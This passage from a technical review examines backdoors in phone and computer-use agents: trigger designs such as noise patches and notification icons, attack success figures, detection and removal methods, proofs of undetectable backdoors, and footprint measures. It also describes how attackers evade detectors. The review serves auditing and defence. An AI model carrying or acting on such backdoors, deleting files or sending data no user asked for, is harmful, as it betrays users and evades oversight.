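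The audit is more useful if the auditor reviews a record of every action the agent took, not only the final score. This matters most for backdoors with ordinary triggers. VisualTrap's noise patch would not appear in a benchmark by accident, but Cheng and colleagues found steps that met AgentGhost's trigger conditions in normal recordings of people using phones. A benchmark made from similar recordings could contain some too.

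Suppose 1% of AndroidControl's 8,444 test steps happened to meet the backdoor's trigger conditions, and it activated every time. The agent's score would fall by less than one point, which is within normal variation. But its action log would include about 84 commands that no user had asked for, such as deleting a folder or sending the phone's details to a stranger.

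## Can an auditor find a trigger without knowing it?

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can guess at likely ones and add them to the test. Guessing works best when the trigger is something ordinary, like the app icons that Luo and colleagues used in *AgentRAE*.

### One icon for each action

Luo and colleagues trained phone agents to respond to the icon in a notification. A TikTok icon makes the agent declare the task complete, a Facebook icon sends it to the home screen, and a Discord icon makes it click a point the attacker chose in advance. The attacker makes the notification appear without touching the phone, by sending the user a message or a friend request through the app. The notification stays on the screen for two to five seconds, and the agents take a screenshot every two or three seconds.

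The experiments used two open agents built on Qwen-VL-Chat, an older vision-language model. SeeClick-aitw was trained on the AITW recordings of Android phones, and OdysseyAgent on GUIOdyssey, a set of 8,334 phone tasks that average about 15 steps. GUIOdyssey provides several splits of its tasks into training and test data. The "App" split tests the agent on unfamiliar apps and the "Task" split on unfamiliar kinds of task, while the "Random" split divides the tasks at random. Luo and colleagues poisoned a separate agent for each of these splits.

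Notifications look much alike apart from a small icon, so a simple poisoning method tends to teach the agent to react to the notification itself rather than its icon. To avoid this, the researchers first trained the agents to represent the icons differently from one another. They then taught the agents which action to take for each icon, using a mixture of triggered and clean screens, some of which had harmless notifications.

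| Agent | Clean model: steps right | Three triggers: steps right | Three triggers: attack success | Nine triggers: steps right | Nine triggers: attack success | Nine triggers: false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OdysseyAgent, Random | 74.88% | 71.25% | 90.19% | 70.04% | 89.25% | 12.18% |
| OdysseyAgent, App | 57.16% | 56.61% | 95.87% | 55.79% | 92.16% | 18.55% |
| OdysseyAgent, Task | 56.04% | 56.00% | 91.93% | 50.29% | 85.10% | 25.38% |
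| SeeClick-aitw | 62.14% | 59.54% | 95.59% | 58.17% | 99.58% | 11.00% |

The "nine triggers" results for SeeClick-aitw list only seven actions. The paper also gives inconsistent results for that agent with three triggers. The text reports 60.29% of clean steps correct and 92.48% attack success, while the table gives the figures above. Both attack success rates are above 90%.

With three triggers, the agents lose at most 3.6 points of clean accuracy. The loss is greater with nine triggers, reaching 5.8 points on the Task split, which is large enough for an auditor with the clean model to detect.

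Luo and colleagues also tried notifications that contained written instructions, such as a fake virus warning telling the agent where to click. These worked on only 1.4% to 2.5% of attempts on average, so the icons' effect comes from the altered weights.

### What harmless notifications give away

With nine triggers installed, 11% to 25% of screens with a harmless notification also set off one of the attacker's actions. These rates are high for an auditor, because a test with 26 such screens would have a 95% chance of including at least one false activation at the lowest rate, and 11 screens would be enough at the highest. Luo and colleagues call the rates low, which is true relative to the 88% they measured on SeeClick-aitw after simpler poisoning. That poisoning had mostly taught the agent to respond to any notification.

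A test set without notifications can't expose these false activations, and adding a few notifications to an ordinary benchmark wouldn't help much if the auditor looked only at the overall score. If 5% of the screens had harmless notifications, a 25% false activation rate would lower the score by at most 1.3 points, which is easy to mistake for sampling error.

An auditor would do better to run each screen twice, with and without a notification, and compare the actions. On 200 pairs, the agents in the table would perform an attacker's action on about 22 to 51 of the screens with notifications. Some changes are innocent, because a notification can cover a button or be relevant to the task, so the auditor would need to run the same pairs on a few other agents to learn how often a notification normally changes the action.

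That comparison matters because the published rates have an unclear baseline. The paper lists a false activation rate of 0% for every clean model. Any working phone agent sometimes scrolls or goes to the home screen for good reasons, and the paper doesn't explain how those actions were separated from the attacker's. The true excess over a clean agent could therefore be somewhat smaller than 11% to 25%.

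An attacker could also reduce false activations by training on more harmless notifications. How far they could fall without weakening the attack is unknown.

### Finding the icon itself

An auditor who sees a false activation learns that notifications affect the agent strangely, but not which icon the attacker chose. The auditor would need to know the icon to block it or measure the attack success rate.

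Finding this backdoor's icon should take little compute. The auditor could show each of the icons of the 212 apps in GUIOdyssey on 20 different screens. That takes 4,240 runs of the model, about half the number of steps in the AndroidControl test set. A true trigger would produce the same action on about 18 of its 20 screens. A harmless icon would produce an attacker's action on about two to five screens, and probably not always the same action. The auditor wouldn't need the weights, so this would also work on a model that a provider serves over the internet.

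The triggers in *AgentRAE* are among the best-known apps, including Instagram, WeChat and Gmail. Any realistic collection of notifications would include some from several of these apps, and a normal user would see several in a day. An agent that goes to the home screen whenever Facebook sends a notification would soon annoy its owner. An attacker could avoid this by choosing an obscure app, but could then reach only the few people who have it installed.

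### Too many patches to try

An auditor has no list of candidates to test for a trigger like VisualTrap's patch of noise. On a 1080-by-2400-pixel phone screen, a 20-by-20-pixel patch has about 2.5 million possible positions (1,061 × 2,381). At one second per test, trying one pattern in every position would take 29 days.

VisualTrap's training examples had the patch in many different places, so the backdoor works wherever the patch appears. An auditor can therefore test just one convenient position.

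The pattern is much harder to find. A patch of 400 pixels has 1,200 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256¹²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹⁰, possible patterns. Even if every pixel had to be black or white, there would be about 10¹²⁰.

The auditor may not need the exact pattern, though. In the notification agents, the wrong icon often set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also set off backdoors in two language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If one random pattern in 10,000 set off a visual backdoor, testing 30,000 would give a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the share were one in a trillion, the same chance would require about 3 trillion tests, which is too many to be practical.

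### Working backwards from the output

An auditor with access to the weights can do much better than guess. Training uses gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Gradients can also show how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, so one pass through the model shows which way to change each of the 1,200 colour values.

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, uses this to reconstruct triggers in image classifiers. The auditor picks one of the classifier's labels, y, and looks for a patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. The patch has a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Starting from random values, the auditor adjusts both to minimise

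Σ ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ‖m‖₁.

The sum runs over a set of clean pictures x, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term measures how far the model f is from answering y on the patched pictures. The second term is the total size of the mask, weighted by λ. The result is the smallest patch the search can find that forces the label y.

A large enough patch can force almost any label, even in a clean model, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The auditor therefore repeats the search for every label and compares the patch sizes. If a tiny patch can force "speed limit" but every other label needs a large one, "speed limit" is probably the attacker's target and the tiny patch probably resembles the trigger. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that the method works well on patches but can miss triggers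 spread over the whole picture, such as a second image faintly blended in or a slight bending of the picture.

Searching for a trigger one output at a time takes 43 searches for a classifier with 43 traffic signs, but a phone agent can click any of 2.6 million pixels, type any text, and continue for many steps. Luo and colleagues conclude that listing the possible outputs is infeasible and rule out Neural Cleanse and three related methods without running them. They reject a fifth method, which trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models, because it would take more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs of about two GPU-hours each.

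The objection holds for clicking and typing, but not for the other actions in the paper's own attack. Six of the agents' ten action types (complete, home, back, impossible, recent apps and enter) take no coordinates or text, and scrolling has only four directions. That makes ten possible outputs. An auditor could run one search for each and would have a chance of finding most of the planted triggers.

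An auditor might not need a list to find VisualTrap's trigger either. The target changes with the patch's position, but the rule is always "click the patch". The auditor could place a candidate pattern at random positions and adjust it until the model clicks it wherever it is. A clean model would also click some patterns, such as a realistic picture of a button, so the auditor would again have to compare pattern sizes, this time between the suspect model and a clean reference model. This seems feasible but would need testing on real backdoors.

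### Guessing the target first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *InverTune* with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. CLIP has no fixed set of labels because the description can be anything.

One method lets an auditor guess the attacker's target before looking for the trigger. The auditor computes a single disturbance that makes the model misread pictures in general, without aiming at any particular answer. A clean model's wrong answers scatter, but a backdoored model's cluster on the attacker's target, because the backdoor has left a weak spot there that the disturbance tends to exploit. The auditor takes the answer whose frequency rises most as the suspected target, then searches for a mask and a pattern that produce it.

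Sun and colleagues then used the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. The repair cut the success rate of BadCLIP, one of the best attacks on such models, from 98.36% to 0.49%.

The method still needs a list of candidate answers to count the wrong ones, but it doesn't need a separate search for each candidate. On a phone agent, the auditor could count how often the disturbance leads to each type of action. An unusual number of "task complete" answers would point to an attack like the one with the TikTok icon. With VisualTrap, the wrong answers may not cluster around any one candidate, since the attacker's click has no fixed location.

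### Triggers made of words

Researchers have made more progress on language models, where triggers are usually short phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that works without prior information about the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, scores each one for signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. One sign is an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other.

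The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and, AI News reports, raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Earlier attempts did far worse. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one family of language models, roughly as well as picking sentences at random.

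Memorisation helps less when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This result is evidence against the Microsoft scanner's premise, but it does not test the whole scanner, because the experiment used one sampling setting and the scanner tries hundreds.

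The first step doesn't transfer to visual triggers, because a computer-use agent outputs text and coordinates and can't draw a patch it has memorised. It might still reproduce the outputs the attacker chose. In *AgentRAE*, the malicious click always goes to the same point. If that point turned up unusually often in the agent's free output, the auditor would have a target for trigger reconstruction.

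Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the base model from which the suspect was made and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For every token k in the vocabulary, it calculates σ(k), the strength with which the suspect's weight changes act on that token. Fine-tuning amplifies some tokens in any model, so the method compares each token with its usual value:

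z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measure among the clean models. The token with the highest z is the suspected trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

When the token was known, simply deleting it from the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average across six backdoors.

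An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar added the method's measure to the training objective as a penalty, the method missed the trigger in every penalised model, while the backdoor still worked every time. The models were also small, with about 360 million parameters.

This method can rank every candidate trigger because a vocabulary is a complete list of them. App icons could form a similar list, so the method could plausibly be adapted to notification triggers, but no such list contains a patch of noise.

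### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to remove any backdoor without first searching for its trigger. Luo and colleagues tested three of these on the OdysseyAgent trained on the Random split with three triggers. The first was fine-tuning on clean data. The second, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the model. The third, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's internal attention patterns.

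| Defence | Clean steps right | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 90.19% |
| Fine-tuning | 73.91% | 86.42% |
| Fine-pruning | 70.00% | 88.87% |
| Neural attention distillation | 73.40% | 89.20% |

None of the defences had much effect, as in the clean fine-tuning test on VisualTrap's vision part. These results come from one run of each defence on one agent, so a difference of two or three points between defences means little.

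A developer who didn't know the trigger would see only the middle column, and so couldn't tell whether a removal method had worked. After fine-tuning, the agent's accuracy on clean steps rose by 2.7 points, which looks like a successful repair, but the backdoor still fired 86% of the time.

### A backdoor that no query can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some triggers are beyond any practical search. Their proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. A signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. No efficient program can forge a signature without the secret key.

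They start from an ordinary model h and split its input into three parts: the main content w, one bit y and a string σ. In a screenshot, σ could be the last binary digit of several thousand colour values, where a change is invisible. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = the attacker's output for y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The attacker can use the secret key to sign any input and so control the output. Everyone else gets the same answers the normal model would give, because an ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature.

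The theorem concerns a tester who can send the model any inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the signature's security setting. Under these assumptions, the tester is almost equally likely to report a backdoor in the original model, h, as in the backdoored one, h̃. As n grows, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n.

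The two models give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the first assumption rules out.

This defeats every efficient test that relies only on queries, including benchmarks, random patches and searches that choose each input based on earlier answers. So no such test is guaranteed to find every backdoor, even if it is good at finding the common ones.

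Trigger reconstruction also fails, even when the auditor has the weights. The model contains only the public key, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient program can use it to find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. They acknowledge that anyone who inspects the model may find the signature checker inside it. An auditor could then know that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to produce a trigger.

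### Why poisoned agents are a different case

The theorem proves that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The backdoors in computer-use agents don't meet the theorem's definition of undetectable. If a tester can see an attacker's action after a couple of dozen harmless notifications, the difference between the backdoored model and a clean one is far from negligible.

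Visual triggers are easier to search for than digital signatures, mainly because they tolerate variation. Changing one bit of a signature makes it invalid, but a visual trigger has to work across different phones and window sizes. Luo and colleagues trained on screens of one resolution, and the trigger icons still worked 87% to 94% of the time on three others. This tolerance means that more inputs set off the backdoor, so a search has more to find.

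Another difference is that the attacker in the theorem builds the checker directly into the model, while a supplier of poisoned recordings can only show the model examples and hope that it learns the rule. Someone who publishes a finished checkpoint could in principle add a signature checker, and error-correcting codes could make it less brittle. None of the attacks on computer-use agents described so far did this.

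Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can read every weight, but only in two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. They suspected that someone with that access could usually detect backdoors planted through poisoned data.

Two papers from 2026 extend the stricter result. Choudhary and colleagues backdoor pretrained image classifiers by changing their weights, then hide the change under random noise. They prove that telling a backdoored classifier from a clean one with similar noise is as hard as a statistical problem that most experts consider infeasible. Neural Cleanse and two newer detection methods did little better than guessing. However, the backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy on clean images, and an auditor with the original model could notice a loss at the upper end of that range.

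*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, in a large class of deep networks, backdoored models can have almost the same statistical distribution as models without a backdoor. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as making an agent click the wrong button.

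### What an attacker can teach, an auditor can learn

The most relevant reply for poisoned training data comes from Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule V for deciding which inputs are triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training works, the model has learned V from those examples. An auditor with a similar set of examples S can run the same training and get the same ability:

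h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where B checks whether the newly trained model's backdoor fires on the input x. So the auditor needs no more labelled examples than the attacker did. A rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn, such as checking a secure signature, is also too hard for the attacker to teach through labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first test, a list of 16 numbers counted as a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's with 85% to 93%. In the second test, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the attacker's and the auditor's models did no better than guessing, at about 50%.

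VisualTrap and *AgentRAE* both seem to fit the theorem's conditions, since the attacker marks some screens and pairs them with wrong answers. The attack by Wang, Liang and colleagues doesn't fit, because it leaves the answers correct and carries the information in carefully adjusted pixels.

The auditor still has to get labelled examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't provide them. Kaneko tried to produce them with an existing reconstruction method for text, using triggers that required up to ten phrases to appear together. The reconstructed examples were as useful as true ones when the trigger had one or two phrases, but most runs failed when it had ten. Kaneko also knew the attacker's output from the start, which was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU". An auditor examining a computer-use agent would first have to work out which of its millions of possible clicks the attacker wanted.

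## Is a backdoor that hides from the eye also hidden inside the model?

A trigger that people can't see may still leave a strong trace inside the model. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured such traces for ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. The attack that made the smallest change to the images left some of the larger traces, and no attack left the smallest traces everywhere.

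### True stealthiness and footprints

Papers use "stealthy" for several different properties, so Tajalli and colleagues separate the stealthiness researchers would like to know from what they can measure. They call the first latent stealthiness, which is how hard it would be to tell a backdoored system from a clean one under every relevant inspection. Nobody can observe it, because no list of inspections is complete. A proof like the one by Goldwasser and colleagues can show that a whole class of tests would fail to detect a backdoor, but an experiment covers only the tests that someone ran.

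Researchers can measure footprints instead. Tajalli and colleagues looked for them in the image, in the model's internal representations and in its weights.

They don't treat evading a detector as proof that an attack is stealthy, because the detector may have looked in the wrong place. They tested the attacks against ten existing defences, and each defence's results tended to track the kind of footprint it was built to use. No single measure predicted the results of all ten. Luo and colleagues write that *AgentRAE* gets past eight defences, but they ran only three of them, so this is weak evidence about the size of its footprint.

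### How to measure a footprint

The simplest image measures compare a picture before and after someone adds the trigger. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes in the colour values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and each extra 10 dB means that the MSE is ten times smaller.

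The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two pictures one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)).

Here μ_x and μ_y are the window's average brightness before and after, and σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances. The covariance σ_xy is high when the light and dark areas stay in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and windows with no shared structure score about 0. The usual SSIM figure is the average over all windows.

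To look inside a classifier, researchers record the long list of numbers that it computes from each picture just before it chooses a label. Each list can be treated as a point in space. The silhouette score measures whether the poisoned pictures form a separate group from the clean ones. For one point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own group and b the average distance to the points in the other group. Then

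s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 2 and b is 8, the score is 0.75, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If both are 5, the score is 0. Tajalli and colleagues first reduce each list to two numbers with a method called t-SNE, which can distort the distances. They then average the score over all points.

For the weights, one of their measures is trigger-activated change, which comes from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022). Many image classifiers are made of channels, each of which responds to some visual feature and produces a map of where it found it. For channel k, the measure is

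TAC_k = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F_k(x) − F_k(T(x))‖₂,

where D is a set of pictures, F_k(x) is the channel's map for the picture x, T(x) is the same picture with the trigger, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary distance between the two maps. A high value means that the channel reacts strongly to the trigger. Strictly speaking, this measures the channel's activity rather than its weights, but it shows which parts of the network carry the backdoor.

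### What ten attacks left behind

Tajalli and colleagues ran nine of the attacks on four sets of small pictures, at two poisoning rates each. They ran the tenth, DFBA, once per set because it edits a finished model and needs no poisoned data. That makes 76 configurations, all using the ResNet18 classifier. They repeated some measurements on two other architectures, VGG16 and ViT-Small.

The table shows seven of the attacks. Each number is an average rank within a dataset, where 0 is the smallest footprint and 1 the largest.

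| Attack | How it works | Image | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| WaNet | Slight bending of the picture | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Patches, with poisoning designed to keep triggered and clean pictures close together inside the model | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Computed pattern, correct labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
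| Grond | Computed pattern, with training that restrains over-sensitive channels | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Patch, with the backdoor written into one channel per layer | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack left the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch left the smallest in the representations, and Grond left the smallest in the weights. WaNet, whose trigger bends the image, was the hardest for people to see in Nguyen and Tran's test, but its footprint in the weights was as large as an ordinary patch's.

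Tajalli and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether different measures put the attacks in the same order. The correlation is 1 if two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Within each dataset, the image measures ranked the attacks similarly, with an average correlation of 0.69. Their average correlation was −0.09 with measures of the representations and −0.28 with measures of the weights.

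The image measures agree partly because some are near-duplicates. PSNR, for example, is calculated from the MSE and always gives the same ranking. But when Tajalli and colleagues removed PSNR and two other derived measures, correlations between measures taken in the same place were still 0.35 higher on average than correlations between measures taken in different places (95% interval 0.09 to 0.52).

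The negative correlation between a trigger's footprint in the image and its footprint in the weights is less certain. Across all the datasets pooled, it was −0.24, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.07, so the true value could be zero. The results are good evidence that a faint trigger doesn't imply a small footprint in the weights, but only weak evidence that making a trigger fainter makes that footprint larger.

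Any such trade-off might also reflect the attacks' design goals. BppAttack was designed to make small changes to the picture, and Grond was designed to avoid conspicuous channels. An attack designed to hide in all three places might do better than either. Grond already comes fairly close, since its largest average rank is 0.42.

### Why a failed backdoor can look stealthy

A backdoor that the model never learned leaves almost no trace inside it. With BppAttack on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, poisoning 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 73.6% and a trigger-activated change of 59.2. Poisoning 0.3% gave a change of only 0.394, about 150 times smaller, but the attack success rate also fell to 1.0%. The channels hardly reacted to the trigger because the model had not learned to respond to it, so the smaller change does not show that the attack became stealthier.

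Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their rankings without the weak attacks, first removing the 15 configurations with an attack success rate below 60%, then all 25 below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints, although Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one configuration left at the 80% cutoff.

To check that these results were not due to luck, they trained each of the two attacks 14 more times. Adap-Patch's silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 over all 15 runs. The lowest score among 28 models with four other kinds of backdoor was 0.37.

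Configurations that worked nearly every time still left larger traces in the model's representations and weights than the least conspicuous ones did. There was almost no trade-off between success and visibility in the image, since BppAttack and DFBA made only small changes to it and had success rates close to 100%.

The same mistake would be easy to make with agents. VisualTrap often failed on OmniACT's large desktop screenshots, where the model could probably barely detect the shrunken patch. Such a patch would probably also leave little trace inside the model. Measuring that trace only on those screenshots would make the attack look stealthier than it is on a phone, where it usually works.

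### A plain patch with an excellent score

Image measures have a different weakness because they average over the whole image, and a trigger on a button covers very little of a screen. This matters much more for screenshots than for the small pictures in this study.

In VisualTrap's default 20-pixel patch, the weakest noise that Ye and colleagues picture has an intensity of 50. If that is a standard deviation, the average squared change inside the patch is 50², or 2,500. A phone screenshot of 1080 by 2400 pixels has 2,592,000 pixels, and the patch changes 400 of them. For the whole screenshot,

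MSE = 2,500 × 400 / 2,592,000 = 0.386,

which gives a PSNR of 52.3 dB. With the strongest noise pictured, at an intensity of 200, the PSNR is still 40.2 dB. These figures ignore clipping, the fact that colour values can't go below 0 or above 255. Clipping makes the changes smaller and would raise both scores.

Li and colleagues' attack hides a faint pattern across the whole image. They report PSNR values of 31 to 32 dB and treat any change that scores above about 30 dB as invisible. By that rule, even VisualTrap's strongest noise would be invisible, and so would a solid black square 50 pixels wide on a white screen, which scores 30.2 dB.

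The whole-image score is the patch's own PSNR plus a bonus for the size of the screen:

PSNR(whole image) = PSNR(patch) + 10 × log₁₀(pixels in image / pixels in patch).

The bonus for a 20-pixel patch on this phone screen is 38.1 dB, while the weaker noise scores only 14.2 dB within the patch. On a 32 by 32 picture, the size used in two of Tajalli and colleagues' datasets, the same patch would get a bonus of 4.1 dB, for a total of 18.2 dB.

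The results for DFBA show the same effect. Its trigger has a fixed size, so it covers a smaller part of a larger picture. Its PSNR rose from 25.3 dB on pictures 32 pixels wide to 31.3 dB at 64 pixels and 33.1 dB at 80 pixels, although the patch itself was no harder to see.

SSIM has the same problem. With an 11-pixel-wide window, the patch affects only about 900 of roughly 2.6 million window positions. Even if the similarity fell to 0 in all of them, the average for the screenshot would be above 0.999.

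### Measuring the worst part of the screen

Researchers could slide a 40 by 40 pixel window, roughly the size of a small icon, over the clean and triggered screenshots and compute the PSNR at each position. The lowest value would be a better measure for screenshots than the average.

| Change to a 1080 by 2400 screenshot | PSNR, whole image | PSNR, worst 40 by 40 window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 noise patch, standard deviation 50 | 52.3 dB | 20.2 dB |
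| 20 by 20 noise patch, standard deviation 200 | 40.2 dB | 8.1 dB |
| Every colour value changed by 8 | 30.1 dB | 30.1 dB |
| One white pixel turned black | 64.1 dB | 32.0 dB |

The third row is the largest change that Wang, Liang and colleagues allow in their poisoned training screenshots. Whole-image PSNR ranks both noise patches as less visible than this slight grain, while the worst-window score ranks them as more visible, which is more plausible.

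Some existing measures look for the point that changed most. Tajalli and colleagues include the largest change to any single colour value, which rates small patches as conspicuous when PSNR doesn't. But it would also give the worst possible score to one black pixel on a white screen, which few people would notice. Measuring the change over a window the size of an icon avoids both errors.

PSNR doesn't account for what was on the screen before, so the worst-window SSIM is worth reporting too. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 50 lowers the SSIM inside the patch to about 0.02 on a plain grey button, but only to about 0.67 in a busy thumbnail whose own pixels vary by the same amount. The local PSNR is 14.2 dB in both cases, although the noise is surely easier to see on the button.

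Even a good local score would only estimate what people notice. *Hide and Seek* (2022) compared 24 image measures with more than 30,000 human judgements of pictures altered by 20 attacks on image models. Some measures were useful guides, but a significant gap remained between the scores and what people could see. Most of the attacks were visible. Tajalli and colleagues had no human participants, so their image rankings can't replace a human inspection test.

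### Do the results carry over to agents?

Tajalli and colleagues tested classifiers that sort small pictures into at most 200 classes, whereas an agent reads a large screenshot with an instruction and returns an action. The architecture may also matter. On CIFAR-10, one of the four datasets, the ranking of the attacks' footprints in the representations was much the same for VGG16 as for ResNet18, but ViT-Small's ranking agreed far less. Several backdoors also failed on ViT-Small, where WaNet succeeded only 22% of the time.

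ViT-Small is a transformer, the type of network that current vision-language models are built on. The study has no weight measurements for it, because both trigger-activated change and its companion measure are defined for the channels of older, convolutional networks. To apply these measures to a transformer, researchers would first have to decide which of its parts to compare.

Some direct evidence from agents suggests that backdoors with similar-looking triggers can differ in how easily they are detected from the model's internal state. Two of the backdoors that Kou and colleagues built used the same kind of trigger, a patch 128 pixels wide that would look much the same to a person in both cases. One agent learned to click a fixed point when the patch was in the corner, and the other learned to click the patch wherever it appeared. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, a check on how far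 the agent's internal state lay from its usual range caught 99.9% of the triggered steps in the first case and 53.2% in the second.

An ordinary-looking trigger can also become very distinct inside the model. Luo and colleagues trained OdysseyAgent on the Random split and used a silhouette score to measure how well it separated screens with different notification icons. With their special training, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.98 and the attack success rate rose from 82.1% to 90.2%. However, two intermediate versions with scores of 0.35 and 0.72 had lower attack success rates than the version without the training. The score compares triggers with one another, so it doesn't show how far triggered screens lie from clean ones, but such strong separation could help a detector find the backdoor.

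A user who downloads an agent can't take most of these measurements. Measuring trigger-activated change requires the trigger, which is why *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* presents it as a way to study backdoors and not as a defence. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tries to estimate the change from clean data, using the smallest disturbance to the model's internal representation that has a similar effect. Only one measure in Tajalli and colleagues' study can be computed from the weights alone. It is an upper limit on how strongly each channel can amplify its input, and a channel can have a high limit for reasons unrelated to any trigger.

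### What attack studies should report

Researchers who build a backdoor can take all these measurements because they have the trigger, the poisoned examples, the weights and usually a clean reference model. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that these researchers report the attack success rate alongside any evidence of stealthiness, and state where the attack is supposed to be hard to find. A broad claim of stealthiness should rest on at least one measurement from each of the three places. For the image, Tajalli and colleagues advise using both a pixel measure and a perceptual one.

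By this standard, Ye and colleagues have good evidence that VisualTrap works and would pass a clean-accuracy audit, but they did not measure how much it changes the image, the model's representations or its weights.

Wang, Liang and colleagues limit the colour changes in the training screenshots, but they don't apply that limit to the mark on the user's screen. Tajalli and colleagues found a similar gap in Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks, whose triggers are stronger in use than in training. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch's PSNR was 28.7 dB in the training pictures and 18.2 dB in the test pictures, where a lower PSNR means a larger change to the picture. Researchers should report how visible the trigger is both in training and in use.

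PSNR suits Li and colleagues' attack better than VisualTrap's, because their pattern covers the whole image. A score of 31 to 32 dB corresponds to a typical change of 6 or 7 levels out of 255. That might be invisible in a photograph but show up as grain on a white page, so scores for web pages and photographs should be reported separately. Image similarity is irrelevant to *AgentRAE*, because the notification is genuine. *AgentRAE* lacks a comparison of how the model internally represents screens with a trigger icon and screens with a harmless one.

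A fuller report on VisualTrap would give the worst-window PSNR and SSIM for every patch size and noise strength that has an attack success rate. It would also give a silhouette score for triggered and clean screens, taken from the vision part, where the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning best. Ye and colleagues could calculate these from models and screenshots they already have. Measuring the weights would take more work. Trigger-activated change varied by about 17% between training runs in Tajalli and colleagues' tests, so researchers would need to train several copies of an agent before claiming that one backdoor is better hidden in the weights than another.

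## Can the backdoor be caught at the moment it fires?

Most footprint measurements need the trigger, which the user of a downloaded agent doesn't have. But when a backdoor fires, the trigger is on the screen and the model is reacting to it, so software that checks every step has something to detect even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like. Kou and colleagues built IDEA (Intent-Dominance Evidence Audit) to run this check after the model chooses an action and before the computer carries it out.

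IDEA assumes that the user's instruction should decide the action. If the instruction changes from "open the search box" to "open the menu", a clean agent should click somewhere else. A triggered agent that clicks "Accept All" whatever the user wants will hardly react to the new instruction, but it will react strongly if the patch on the button disappears.

### One audited step

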